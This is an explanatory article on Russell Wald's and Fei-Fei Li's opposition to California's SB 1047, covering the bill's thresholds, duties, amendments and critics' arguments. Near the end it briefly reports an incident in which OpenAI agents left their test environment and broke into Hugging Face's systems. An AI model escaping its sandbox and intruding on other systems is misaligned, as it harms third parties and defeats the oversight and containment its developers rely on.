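# Russell Wald's views on frontier model regulation and California SB 1047

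## Who is Russell Wald, and what would SB 1047 have required?

Russell Wald is executive director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and works on AI policy. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put legal safety duties on the companies that build the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

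HAI is a Stanford University institute that combines AI research with teaching and policy work. It publishes the AI Index, a yearly report on the state of the field, and runs courses for policymakers. One of its co-directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, wrote an op-ed against SB 1047.

Before joining HAI, Wald ran government relations for the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford, from 2016 to 2020, according to Stanford Law School. The portfolio covered national security, cyber and technology policy. Wald then became HAI's first director of policy and later its managing director for policy and society. The Milken Institute's short biography, *Russell Wald*, places both posts between 2020 and 2022. In February 2024, the finance industry association IIF (2024) announced a conversation with Wald, by then deputy director. Wald was executive director by January 2025,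 when The Stanford Daily published *HAI executive director calls for reform in academia to stay competitive* (2025).

Much of Wald's career has involved teaching or lobbying legislators. He co-founded Stanford's Congressional Tech Policy Boot Camp, which educates lawmakers about new technologies, and co-wrote *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), according to Stanford HAI's biography of him, *Russell Wald*. On April 9, 2024, while SB 1047 was still in the state Senate, Wald testified for HAI on a different bill, SB 893, which proposed a California AI research hub. *Russell Wald*, a page in the news organization CalMatters' database of the legislature, records the testimony.

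### Frontier models, training compute and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it is expensive to train. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute is a rough measure of capability, but a developer can calculate it.

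The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on additional data. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and can change a model's behavior considerably. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them, so open-weight models were the hardest case for the bill.

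### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any "covered model", meaning one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power at average cloud prices. The bill also regulated computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

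No model had clearly reached that threshold while the legislature was considering the bill. In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of it. Their analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold lower, at 10^25.

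Fine-tuning had a separate threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset both compute thresholds by regulation. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

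### What a developer would have owed

The duties all concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's model had not materially contributed. It did not cover bias, deepfakes or job losses.

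Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to set out a testing procedure, explain how the tests dealt with later modifications of the model, and describe the conditions for shutting it down. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy, give the attorney general the full one on request, and make named senior staff responsible for following it.

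Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. It depends on how carefully someone acted, so a bad outcome does not prove a breach. Courts would have weighed the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of other developers with similarly powerful models.

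The shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch", would have obliged a developer to be able to promptly halt the training of a model and the operation of every copy and derivative under its control. It would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines those customers used.

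Several duties continued after release:

- From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted report.
- A senior executive would sign a yearly statement of compliance for the attorney general.
- The developer would report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These included theft of the weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

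The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation for taking concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. This protection was one of the broadest parts of the bill because it also applied to warnings about models too small to count as covered models.

The attorney general could enforce the bill by suing for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The main penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. It applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a missing audit caused no such harm or threat, the attorney general could ask a judge to order compliance but could not collect that penalty.

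The last part of SB 1047 concerned CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research that the University of California would host if possible. The bill would have required only a plan for the cluster, which a 14-member consortium would write if the legislature budgeted money for it. This part of the bill is closest to Wald's own work on public research computing.

### Licensing, liability and disclosure

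Under licensing, a developer needs government permission before training or releasing a model. Liability makes a developer legally responsible for harm, and courts enforce it after harm occurs or when harm threatens. Disclosure rules require a developer to tell the public or an authority what it is doing, even if nothing has gone wrong.

SB 1047 would have imposed liability and disclosure requirements, but developers would not have needed a license or had to wait for the state's approval at any point. The developer would have written the protocol, run the tests and decided whether the remaining risk was reasonable. The first compliance statement would have been due within 30 days after a model's first release or use. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations and guidance, but not individual models.

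Still, SB 1047 was a little more than a liability bill. A pure liability rule lets a company prepare however it likes and pay if things go wrong. SB 1047 would have prescribed much of the preparation, starting before training began, and a court could have stopped a release that broke the rules.

An earlier draft came closer to licensing. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in June, developers would have needed a certificate from a private auditor before using or releasing a covered model, beginning in 2028, and a new state office would have accredited the auditors. The committee still said that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". That was right in the narrow sense that no state official would have approved individual models. But a mandatory certificate from a state-accredited auditor works much like a license, so critics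 of that draft had some reason to call it licensing, though the final text did not include the certificate requirement.

### An example: a $150 million open model and a $50,000 fine-tune

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. A university downloads them and spends $50,000 fine-tuning the model for medical research.

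The company is the developer, so it has all the duties described above, even though it released the model openly. It must be able to shut down the copies on its own servers, but it need not be able to shut down the university's copy, which it does not control. If it breaks the law and serious harm follows, the penalty could reach $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one, plus damages.

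The university would have none of a developer's duties, so it would not need a protocol, an auditor or a compliance statement. Its $50,000 is 1/200 of the dollar threshold for fine-tuning. If $150 million buys 10^26 operations, $50,000 buys about 3 × 10^22, roughly 1/900 of the compute threshold. Ordinary law, such as negligence, would still apply to the university.

It is harder to say whether the company is responsible for the university's model. The bill gave developers duties over "covered model derivatives", but the definition that the California Legislature adopted includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes lightly fine-tuned copies, which one would expect to be the standard case, and the university's model is neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the June draft set no minimum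 cost there. A court might have treated the model as a derivative anyway, because the bill called for a liberal construction in line with its purposes.

Even on the literal reading, the company could still be liable. Its protocol had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of later modification, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning at any price. If someone used the university's version to cause a critical harm, and the original model had materially enabled it, the attorney general could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care before it published the weights.

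Even the bill's supporters knew it was uncertain how well any developer could do this. The committee, which backed the bill, noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behavior after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. The committee considered whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning all the way up to the bill's threshold and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." The bill was later changed to require reasonable care instead of assurance, which eased the problem but did not remove it.

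### How the text changed during 2024

The bill had twelve printed versions, including the original and the final one. Their dates come from FastDemocracy's copy of the legislature's action history, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

- **February 7:** Wiener introduces the bill.
- **March 20 to May 16:** Five rounds of Senate amendments. The March 20 version already included a state entity to oversee model development, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).
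- **May 21:** The Senate passes the bill, 32–1.
- **June 5, June 20 and July 3:** Three rounds of Assembly amendments. The July 3 text then stands for almost seven weeks.
- **August 19 and 22:** The last two rounds of amendments.
- **August 28:** The Assembly passes the bill, 48–16.
- **August 29:** The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9.

Anyone who criticized the bill in July or the first half of August was therefore reading a text that the legislature never sent to the governor. The differences between the June committee draft and the final bill were substantial:

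| | June committee draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Who receives compliance and incident reports | A new Frontier Model Division | The attorney general |
| Outside audit | Certificate required before use or release, from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2026, no certificate |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
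| Shutdown of the original model | Not expressly limited to copies the developer controls | Only copies the developer controls |
| Deletion of a model and its weights | A listed court remedy | Not listed |

Published vote counts differ. Wiener's office announced the Assembly vote as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and the final Senate vote as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists 48 members in favor and 16 against, and the action history lists the Senate vote as 30–9. Opposition had grown as the bill moved through committees. The first committee vote against it came on July 2, from one member of the Assembly Judiciary Committee, and three members of the Appropriations Committee voted no on August 15.

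## What has Wald said about regulating frontier models?

Wald has said fairly little in public about regulating frontier models, mostly in short remarks to journalists. None of the publications that Stanford HAI lists under his name is about SB 1047. The evidence for his views on the bill consists of an interview that predates it, a social media post and a few paragraphs in Stanford's student newspaper.

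### The 2023 interview

In August 2023, about six months before Wiener introduced the bill, Wald discussed AI regulation with Eliza Strickland of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. His biggest worry was synthetic media. Once convincing fakes are everywhere, he said, people will "choose to believe what they want to believe". NAB Amplify, a website of the National Association of Broadcasters, published two articles about the interview.

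Wald also wanted more transparency about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses. In the other NAB Amplify article, he asks what data goes into these models and "What's the architecture of the compute?" That information would help people find the cause of any later harm.

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were calling for regulation at the time, and Wald was wary of their motives. He thought they wanted to shape the rules early to avoid harsher ones later. He wanted academics and civil society involved too, and rules that would "hold industry's feet to the fire but allow them to innovate". He thought large companies could cope with a strict law, but smaller ones might not survive it.

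Wald said that even if someone came up with the best rules tomorrow, "it would be incredibly difficult for government to enforce it". The United States had invested almost nothing in finding violators. Most of his proposals therefore aimed to build capacity: a national AI strategy, better-informed policymakers, public research infrastructure, easier immigration for science and engineering students, and more ways for academics to work temporarily in government. He admired the European Union for setting rules that other countries follow, but thought Britain balanced regulation and innovation better.

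Wald also raised existential risk himself, as a downside he was "truly concerned about". His example was synthetic biology, which "could create agents that we cannot control" and that might leak from a lab. In the same interview, he warned against the extremes of "This is going to kill us all" and expecting AI to fix everything.

### The post, the veto and the Stanford Daily

In August 2024 Wald posted on X that SB 1047 addressed "unsubstantiated X risk" and neglected immediate harms. "X risk" means existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent disaster of similar scale. Wald objected to the bill's purpose, so the late August amendments, which mostly softened developers' duties, would not have resolved his objection. He also gave Bloomberg Technology an interview about the bill on August 29, the day of the legislature's final vote, according to a list kept by George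 Mason University, where he is a visiting fellow.

Newsom vetoed the bill a month later and asked Li and two others to lead a working group on AI safeguards. Wald welcomed HAI's part in the new effort.

Wald gave his fullest explanation in The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill* on October 20, 2024. He said that regulation should focus on AI's impact and that nobody should govern the technology itself. He also said that much of the fear about AI had no basis in fact, and that acting on it too early could hurt academic work. He asked whether we are going to "put laws on companies for something that's speculative" and in the process keep students from doing good safety research.

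Wald did support one new requirement, mandatory incident reporting, and compared it to safety rules in aviation. Consumers could notify companies of problems, and companies would track incidents independently.

Nearly all of this is the reporter's paraphrase, apart from the question about "speculative" harm. In the article's wording, Wald claims that nobody should govern the technology, but his own wording may have been less sweeping.

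### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Since then Wald has mostly talked about research funding, competition with China and "world models", which are AI systems that represent a physical environment and predict how actions will change it. In March 2025 he and six colleagues answered a White House request for advice on its AI Action Plan. According to Stanford HAI's summary, they urged "evidence-based AI policy". That position fits his complaint about unsubstantiated risk, though the response was a joint document. In April 2026 he told Politico that many officials needed to understand world models better. On May 8 Politico published "5 Questions for Russell Wald", an interview about world models and the AI competition between the United States and China.

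Wald's most detailed recent comments on regulation are in Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), an interview with him, Li and the political scientist Amy Zegart about a policy brief the three wrote with six others. Wald said language models "primarily deal with information risks" such as misinformation, bias and copyright violations. World models can guide robots and vehicles, so their errors can injure or kill people. He wanted policymakers to "get ahead of this technology" before critical systems came to depend on it.

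Wald did not want one set of rules for all world models. The closer a system comes to safety-critical decisions or physical action, he said, "the more rigorous the evaluation needs to be". He also worried that governments would come to rely on private simulations they could neither inspect nor replace, and called for public investment in shared data and test environments.

This position is more precautionary than the one he took on SB 1047, since Wald was asking policymakers to act before most of the harm had occurred. The two positions may differ because here he could point to specific uses, such as driving, where a bad prediction leads to injury in an obvious way.

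### Licensing and liability

Wald does not appear to have taken an explicit public position on licensing or liability. When the August 2026 interviewer named liability as one of the risks in the brief and asked which risk concerned the authors most, Wald talked about market concentration. The interviewer also said that no existing test gave policymakers an adequate basis to approve a world model for safety-critical use, but Li answered rather than Wald.

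Anything beyond what Wald has said is inference. He would probably oppose a license to train or release a frontier model, because the license would regulate the technology before anyone had used it. His 2026 remarks are more compatible with a license for a dangerous use of AI, such as driving.

Wald's view on liability is harder to infer. Making a company pay for the harm it causes regulates impact very directly, so his principle seems to allow it. But SB 1047 relied heavily on liability and required no license, and he still opposed it. He may have objected to the testing and paperwork that came with the liability, or to making developers answer for what other people do with their models. It isn't clear from his public remarks which.

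### The argument, premise by premise

Wald never set out his case against SB 1047 as a formal argument. Pieced together from his 2024 remarks, it goes roughly like this:

1. The catastrophic harms that SB 1047 targeted are speculative.
2. Legal duties on AI developers would hinder research, including safety research by students.
3. Lawmakers should not accept a real cost to research in order to prevent a speculative harm.
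4. Therefore, the law should regulate AI's impacts and leave the technology itself alone.

Wald did not state the third premise, but the argument needs it. Even with it, the conclusion goes too far. The premises support rejecting SB 1047 until better evidence arrives, but not a permanent rule against regulating the technology, because the first premise could stop being true. To justify a permanent rule, Wald would also need to show that rules on impacts can handle catastrophic harm about as well as rules on developers can.

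### Were the harms speculative?

A harm can be speculative because it has never happened, or because there is no good reason to expect it. In 2024 nobody could point to a mass-casualty attack that an AI model had made possible, but people disagreed about whether there was good reason to expect one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill addressed "real and serious concerns with catastrophic risk", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). He did not endorse the bill in the letter, though he thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs. One executive's opinion does not show that a risk is real, and AI companies have some interest in making their products sound powerful, but Amodei was accepting that a bill aimed at companies like his addressed a real problem.

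"X risk" was also a poor description of what the bill covered. A cyberattack on a power grid could cause enough damage to meet the bill's $500 million threshold without threatening humanity's survival, so someone who dismissed the risk of AI-caused extinction could still support SB 1047.

An unlikely harm can still justify regulation if it is large enough. Suppose the bill's safeguards would prevent a $500 million cyberattack that otherwise had a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected saving would be $5 million a year, which might justify a good deal of testing. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected saving would be only $50,000 a year, and the bill would look wasteful. These numbers are invented, but the third premise depends on a comparison like this, and Wald did not offer one.

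Under the bill, a developer whose model could never cause serious harm would have had little to fear from the largest penalties, but it would still have had to pay for tests, audits and reports. Wiener was therefore only partly right when he said in ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* that the bill "should present no issue whatsoever" for critics who called the risks unrealistic, if they really believed that.

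Wald is right that SB 1047 left out immediate harms such as bias and deepfakes, but that is a weak reason to oppose the bill. California lawmakers proposed dozens of other AI bills that year, and ABC News reported that some dealt with algorithmic discrimination and with deepfakes in elections and pornography. Wald would have needed to argue that SB 1047 was taking attention or votes away from those bills.

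Later events have made "speculative" harder to defend, at least for cyberattacks. In September 2026 Wald moderated an HAI panel, described in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, and opened it with an incident in which OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion was real, and it does not fit under the "information risks" that he had associated with language models a month earlier. It was still far from a mass-casualty event, and opening with it does not show that Wald had changed his mind about SB 1047.

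### Does the synthetic biology remark fit the 2024 post?

In 2023 Wald said he was "truly concerned" about existential risk and gave a biological example. A year later he called the existential risk behind SB 1047 "unsubstantiated", although biological weapons were among the first harms the bill listed.

The two can be reconciled. Someone can worry about a danger and still think the evidence is too thin for a law. Wald may also have had different dangers in mind. In 2023 he was talking about what people might do with the technology, including by accident, while "X risk" in 2024 may have meant AI systems escaping human control. If the danger is a leak from a lab, lawmakers could also regulate the lab.

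The second explanation would make the two statements consistent but the post a less accurate description of the bill, which covered human misuse as well as models acting on their own. The first explanation is more charitable, but Wald still has not publicly said what evidence about AI and biology, available before a disaster, would be enough to justify a legal duty.

### Would the bill have burdened research?

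The Stanford Daily reported, apparently relying on Wald, that universities conduct most safety research. It gave no figure, and AI companies also do a great deal of this research. SB 1047 put its main duties on the largest developers, so any effect on students would have been mostly indirect. The bill was most likely to affect them if companies stopped publishing their model weights, an objection that Li developed further.

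Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill codified commitments that the largest AI companies "have already voluntarily made". If so, the bill would have added less work than critics suggested, although its yearly audit would have been mandatory, unlike a voluntary commitment, which a company can quietly drop.

Impact rules can burden researchers too. The university in the earlier fine-tuning example had no developer's duties under SB 1047, but a rule about AI in medicine could apply to it as soon as doctors tried its model on patients. Such a rule might be a good idea, though it moves the burden from a few large developers to many smaller users. Wald had worried in 2023 about what strict laws would do to small organizations.

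### The difference between technology and impact

A rule about technology applies to a model because of its properties, such as the compute used to train it, while a rule about impact applies because of how someone uses the model or what happens as a result. Under an impact rule, a small model that screens job applicants could face strict requirements while a much larger one that writes poems faces none. In his veto statement, Newsom similarly criticized SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting.

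The distinction between regulating a technology and regulating its impacts is useful, but SB 1047 did some of both. It used a technology test, compute, to determine which models it covered, and it listed the impacts developers had to guard against.

Wald's own proposals do not fall clearly on one side either. The transparency he wanted in 2023 would apply to a foundation model regardless of its use, so it is a rule about technology. He could reasonably reply that disclosure isn't governing, but then he should have had no objection in principle to SB 1047's disclosure requirements.

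His worry about enforcement also counts against relying on impact rules alone. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, while an enormous number of businesses and individuals use them. A government that would struggle to supervise the developers would find it much harder to supervise the users.

### Do impact rules come too late?

Courts can address most harms after they happen. If a hiring system discriminates, a court can order the employer to stop and compensate the applicants, and other employers will take notice. This works because the harm is limited and someone can pay for it.

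In a catastrophe, money cannot make up for mass deaths, and a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a developer worth $10 billion causes $100 billion in damage, its owners lose at most a tenth of that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to be careful. The person who misuses the model may not care about the law. The developer is one of the few parties that can both prevent the harm and be expected to obey a rule.

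Impact rules can still apply before harm occurs. Lawmakers can require hospitals to test AI systems before using them, or power companies to strengthen their defenses against attack. Wald's 2026 remarks about stricter evaluation for safety-critical systems suggest he leans toward rules like these, which could prevent some catastrophes without regulating how developers train models.

Rules for users would miss harm that happens before a model has any users. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, argued that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents that summer happened during development and testing, before the models were publicly available. No hospital or power company had chosen to use them, so a rule for users would have applied only to the developer. This is the clearest gap in Wald's position, though it was much less visible in 2024.

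### Can incident reporting work without duties on developers?

Consumers can report problems they notice, and companies can share information voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, already operates under a voluntary information-sharing agreement, according to mattsbiodefense (2026) in *Five Things*, who concluded that sharing information is "not enough".

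But Wald asked for mandatory reporting, so a law would have to specify who must report. Consumers cannot report a model that breaks out of a test environment, because only the developer knows about it, at least at first. A useful law would therefore have to define an incident, require developers to keep the records needed to spot one, and name someone to receive the report. In The Stanford Daily's account of Wald's proposal, customers notify companies and companies keep track, but no public authority receives reports. SB 1047 named the attorney general to receive them.

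Aviation is an awkward comparison for someone who opposes regulating the technology. US airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents to federal investigators, and pilots can report smaller problems confidentially. But federal regulators also approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers and require recorders that preserve evidence of what went wrong. Incident reports are valuable partly because regulators can use them to order changes to the aircraft.

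Incident reporting does suit Wald's position in another way. If the problem with catastrophic risk is a lack of evidence, collecting reports of failures and near misses is a sensible way to get some, with very little burden on researchers. It would work only if developers also had to look for dangerous behavior, since a company that runs few tests will have few incidents to disclose. That would mean at least a modest legal duty to test and monitor frontier models, which is part of what SB 1047 would have required.

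## Do Fei-Fei Li's objections to SB 1047 hold up?

Fei-Fei Li made a much fuller case against SB 1047 than Wald did. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...*, a Fortune op-ed published on August 6, 2024, Li (2024) mainly argued that the bill would make developers liable for misuse they could not foresee, that its shutdown requirement would devastate open-source work, and that academic research would suffer badly. She also argued that the $100 million threshold was arbitrary and that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

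Li was speaking for herself in the op-ed. Neither she nor Fortune's note about her mentions HAI, and Fortune states that commentary pieces give only their authors' views. The op-ed is therefore not evidence of HAI's position, although the California Chamber of Commerce introduced Li as HAI's co-director when it promoted the piece the next day in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*.

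Li criticized the July 3 text, which the legislature amended about two weeks after she published her objections. Some of them were stronger against that version than against the final one.

### Liability for misuse

Li wrote that SB 1047 "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer" if someone misuses a model, and that no developer can predict every use.

This leaves out the condition for liability. Under the July 3 text, a developer broke the law by failing in one of its own duties, such as putting "reasonable safeguards" in place, and misuse by someone else was not in itself a violation. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, replied to Li in an open letter that developers would have to consider only critical harms. The bill required a developer to consider whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, which the developer can at least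 try to test. It did not require the developer to predict that a customer would use the model to write fake reviews, which the developer cannot foresee.

Still, the July 3 text was harsher than Li's critics suggested:

| | July 3 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Model's part in the harm | "Caused or enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| When release is illegal | Unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will" cause or materially enable critical harm |
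| Penalty of 10 to 30 percent of compute cost | Any violation from 2026 | Only violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Executive's yearly compliance document | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |

Wiener himself misdescribed the bill's penalties. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a July 1 letter to two of the bill's opponents, that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety work "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Neither the version current that day nor the July 3 text made the main penalty depend on a catastrophe. The AI company Anthropic complained about this feature of the bill, as Brice (2024) reported in Fortune's *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*. The August amendments brought the bill closer to Wiener's description.

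One August change made the bill stricter for developers. The July 3 text exempted harm caused by information that was publicly accessible elsewhere. The final text exempted such harm only if an ordinary person could reasonably find the information, so publication in an obscure journal would no longer be enough.

Wiener argued more convincingly that SB 1047 did not create liability from nothing, because people can already sue a careless developer of any size if its model injures them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) replied in an August 2 letter that existing liability is limited, because software contracts often rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. That is a fair point about business customers, but the victims of a biological attack would have no contract with the developer, and their losses would not be purely economic. The firm made a stronger point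 when it said that the bill's penalties and court orders went beyond existing law.

Li's prediction that developers would "pull back and act defensively" is harder to dismiss. In an August 7 letter, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that no standardized tests yet existed for showing whether a model could cause a critical harm (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). A developer therefore could not know in advance how much testing a court would consider enough. The later change to "reasonable care" made the standard more familiar but did not supply the missing tests.

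Lofgren overstated the problem when she wrote that the bill required companies to adhere to voluntary guidance that did not yet exist. The bill required them only to "consider" applicable guidance. The companies facing the uncertainty would also have been among the richest in the industry, not the "budding coders" Li worried about.

### The shutdown requirement

Li wrote that the "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", because programmers would fear that the software they download and build on "will be deleted".

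This is her clearest mistake about the text, though the drafting partly excuses it. The July 3 definition of a full shutdown covered the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the requirement didn't apply to a copy on a university's server, which the developer didn't control. But the phrase about control applied only to derivatives, so someone who read "a covered model" alone could think a developer had to be able to stop the original model wherever it was running.

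Wiener had made the same point before Li's op-ed appeared, writing in his July 1 letter that a recent amendment made it "crystal clear" that the requirement stopped once a model left the developer's possession. Marcus read the bill the same way, as did the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2024) in his Fortune reply to Li, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. "Crystal clear" was an exaggeration, since the legislature still had to add "controlled by a developer" to the second item in August. After that, the definition no longer supported Li's reading.

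Her fear of deletion also had some basis, since the July 3 text let a court order a developer to delete a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. But a developer cannot delete a file from someone else's computer, and the order would have extended only to derivatives the developer controlled.

People who use a model through the developer's own servers, however, would lose access in a shutdown. Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". But many companies were already building on such systems, since any company that hosts a model can withdraw it. Under SB 1047, a court could also have ordered the withdrawal. The final text would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

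### Would companies have stopped releasing weights?

The duty to prevent critical harm was the more serious danger to open-weight models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't block a dangerous user or fix a failed safeguard, as it could if it hosted the model itself. It must take all its precautions before release, which makes the same legal standard harder to meet. Lofgren thought developers would stop releasing model weights altogether in response.

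Some supporters of the bill accepted part of this. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledged that a company might withhold a model's weights if it could not publish them and still take reasonable care, and he thought it should. Bengio wrote that he had supported open source all his life but did not think it was always good. His example was an open model that people were using on a large scale to generate child pornography, and that nobody could now withdraw.

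This disagreement is mainly about how many harmless models cautious legal departments would hold back, and has little to do with what the bill required. People who agree that a few models are too dangerous to publish could still disagree about that number. Lofgren cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models without restricting them for the time being. She also noted that Meta had decided not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe, and blamed Europe's precautionary rules.

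The Meta example shows that a company may respond to regulation by withholding a model, but it is weak evidence about SB 1047 because the European rules were different and a company can withhold a product partly to put pressure on regulators. Open weights also raise a problem that Meta did not face in Europe, since, as Mowshowitz pointed out, a model can't be open in Texas and closed in California. If SB 1047 had led Meta to keep a model's weights private, researchers everywhere would have lost access, so Li was right that the effects could extend well beyond the state.

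Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can check the prediction. It was plausible on August 6 and became somewhat less plausible after the amendments, which required a closer connection between the developer's conduct and the harm.

### Academic research

Li predicted that SB 1047 would "deal a death knell to academic AI". The bill would have had almost no direct effect on universities, since none was likely to reach its spending thresholds. The bill may not have covered public universities at all, because its duties applied to a "person", and the definition of that term ended with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that it excluded government bodies. A court would have had to decide whether the University of California was a government body.

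The indirect effect depends on open weights. Li wrote that computer science students study open-weight models and that universities cannot train the next generation without them. But Wiener stated in his July letter that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations, so students could have kept using every open model they already had. Mowshowitz added that most academic work does not involve frontier models because they cost too much to run. If companies had stopped publishing new open models, academics would have fallen further behind over several years. That would have been a real loss, especially for safety researchers who need to examine a model's weights, but "death knell" is far too strong.

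Li also left out the parts of the bill that would have helped researchers. She called for "doubling down on public-sector AI investment" without mentioning CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the July 3 text directed the state to commission. Lofgren opposed the bill but specifically supported CalCompute. The August amendments reduced the CalCompute provision to a plan, but they also required developers to publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports, which academics could have studied.

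Her remaining argument was that the bill would cover universities if governments gave them enough money to train frontier models. That is true, at least for private universities such as Stanford. But a $150 million model doesn't become safer when a university trains it, and complying would probably have been affordable. Mowshowitz cited a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000, or half a percent of $100 million.

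### The $100 million threshold

Li wrote as though the bill covered any model that met either the compute threshold or the $100 million training cost threshold. For a newly trained model, the bill required both. Wiener had added the cost threshold to avoid covering startups by accident.

Any numerical threshold is arbitrary to some extent, since a model that costs $101 million is not noticeably more dangerous than one that costs $99 million. A threshold should be judged by whether models above it are generally riskier than those below it. Wiener argued that a threshold of 10^26 operations excluded models that, on the evidence so far, could not cause critical harm. The White House had used the same figure in an executive order.

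Andreessen Horowitz thought the bill's compute threshold would soon cover too many companies. It cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, successors to a model trained with a tenth of the threshold would exceed the threshold in about 20 months. The firm compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s that restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern smartphone.

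The comparison fails because of the cost test. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so cheap models would never have been covered however many operations they used. The firm's other evidence was weak too:

- It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations. That lower threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, while the three it named (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4) were new models.
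- It noted that many startups had raised more than $100 million. The bill counted the cost of computing power for training one model, not a company's total funding.

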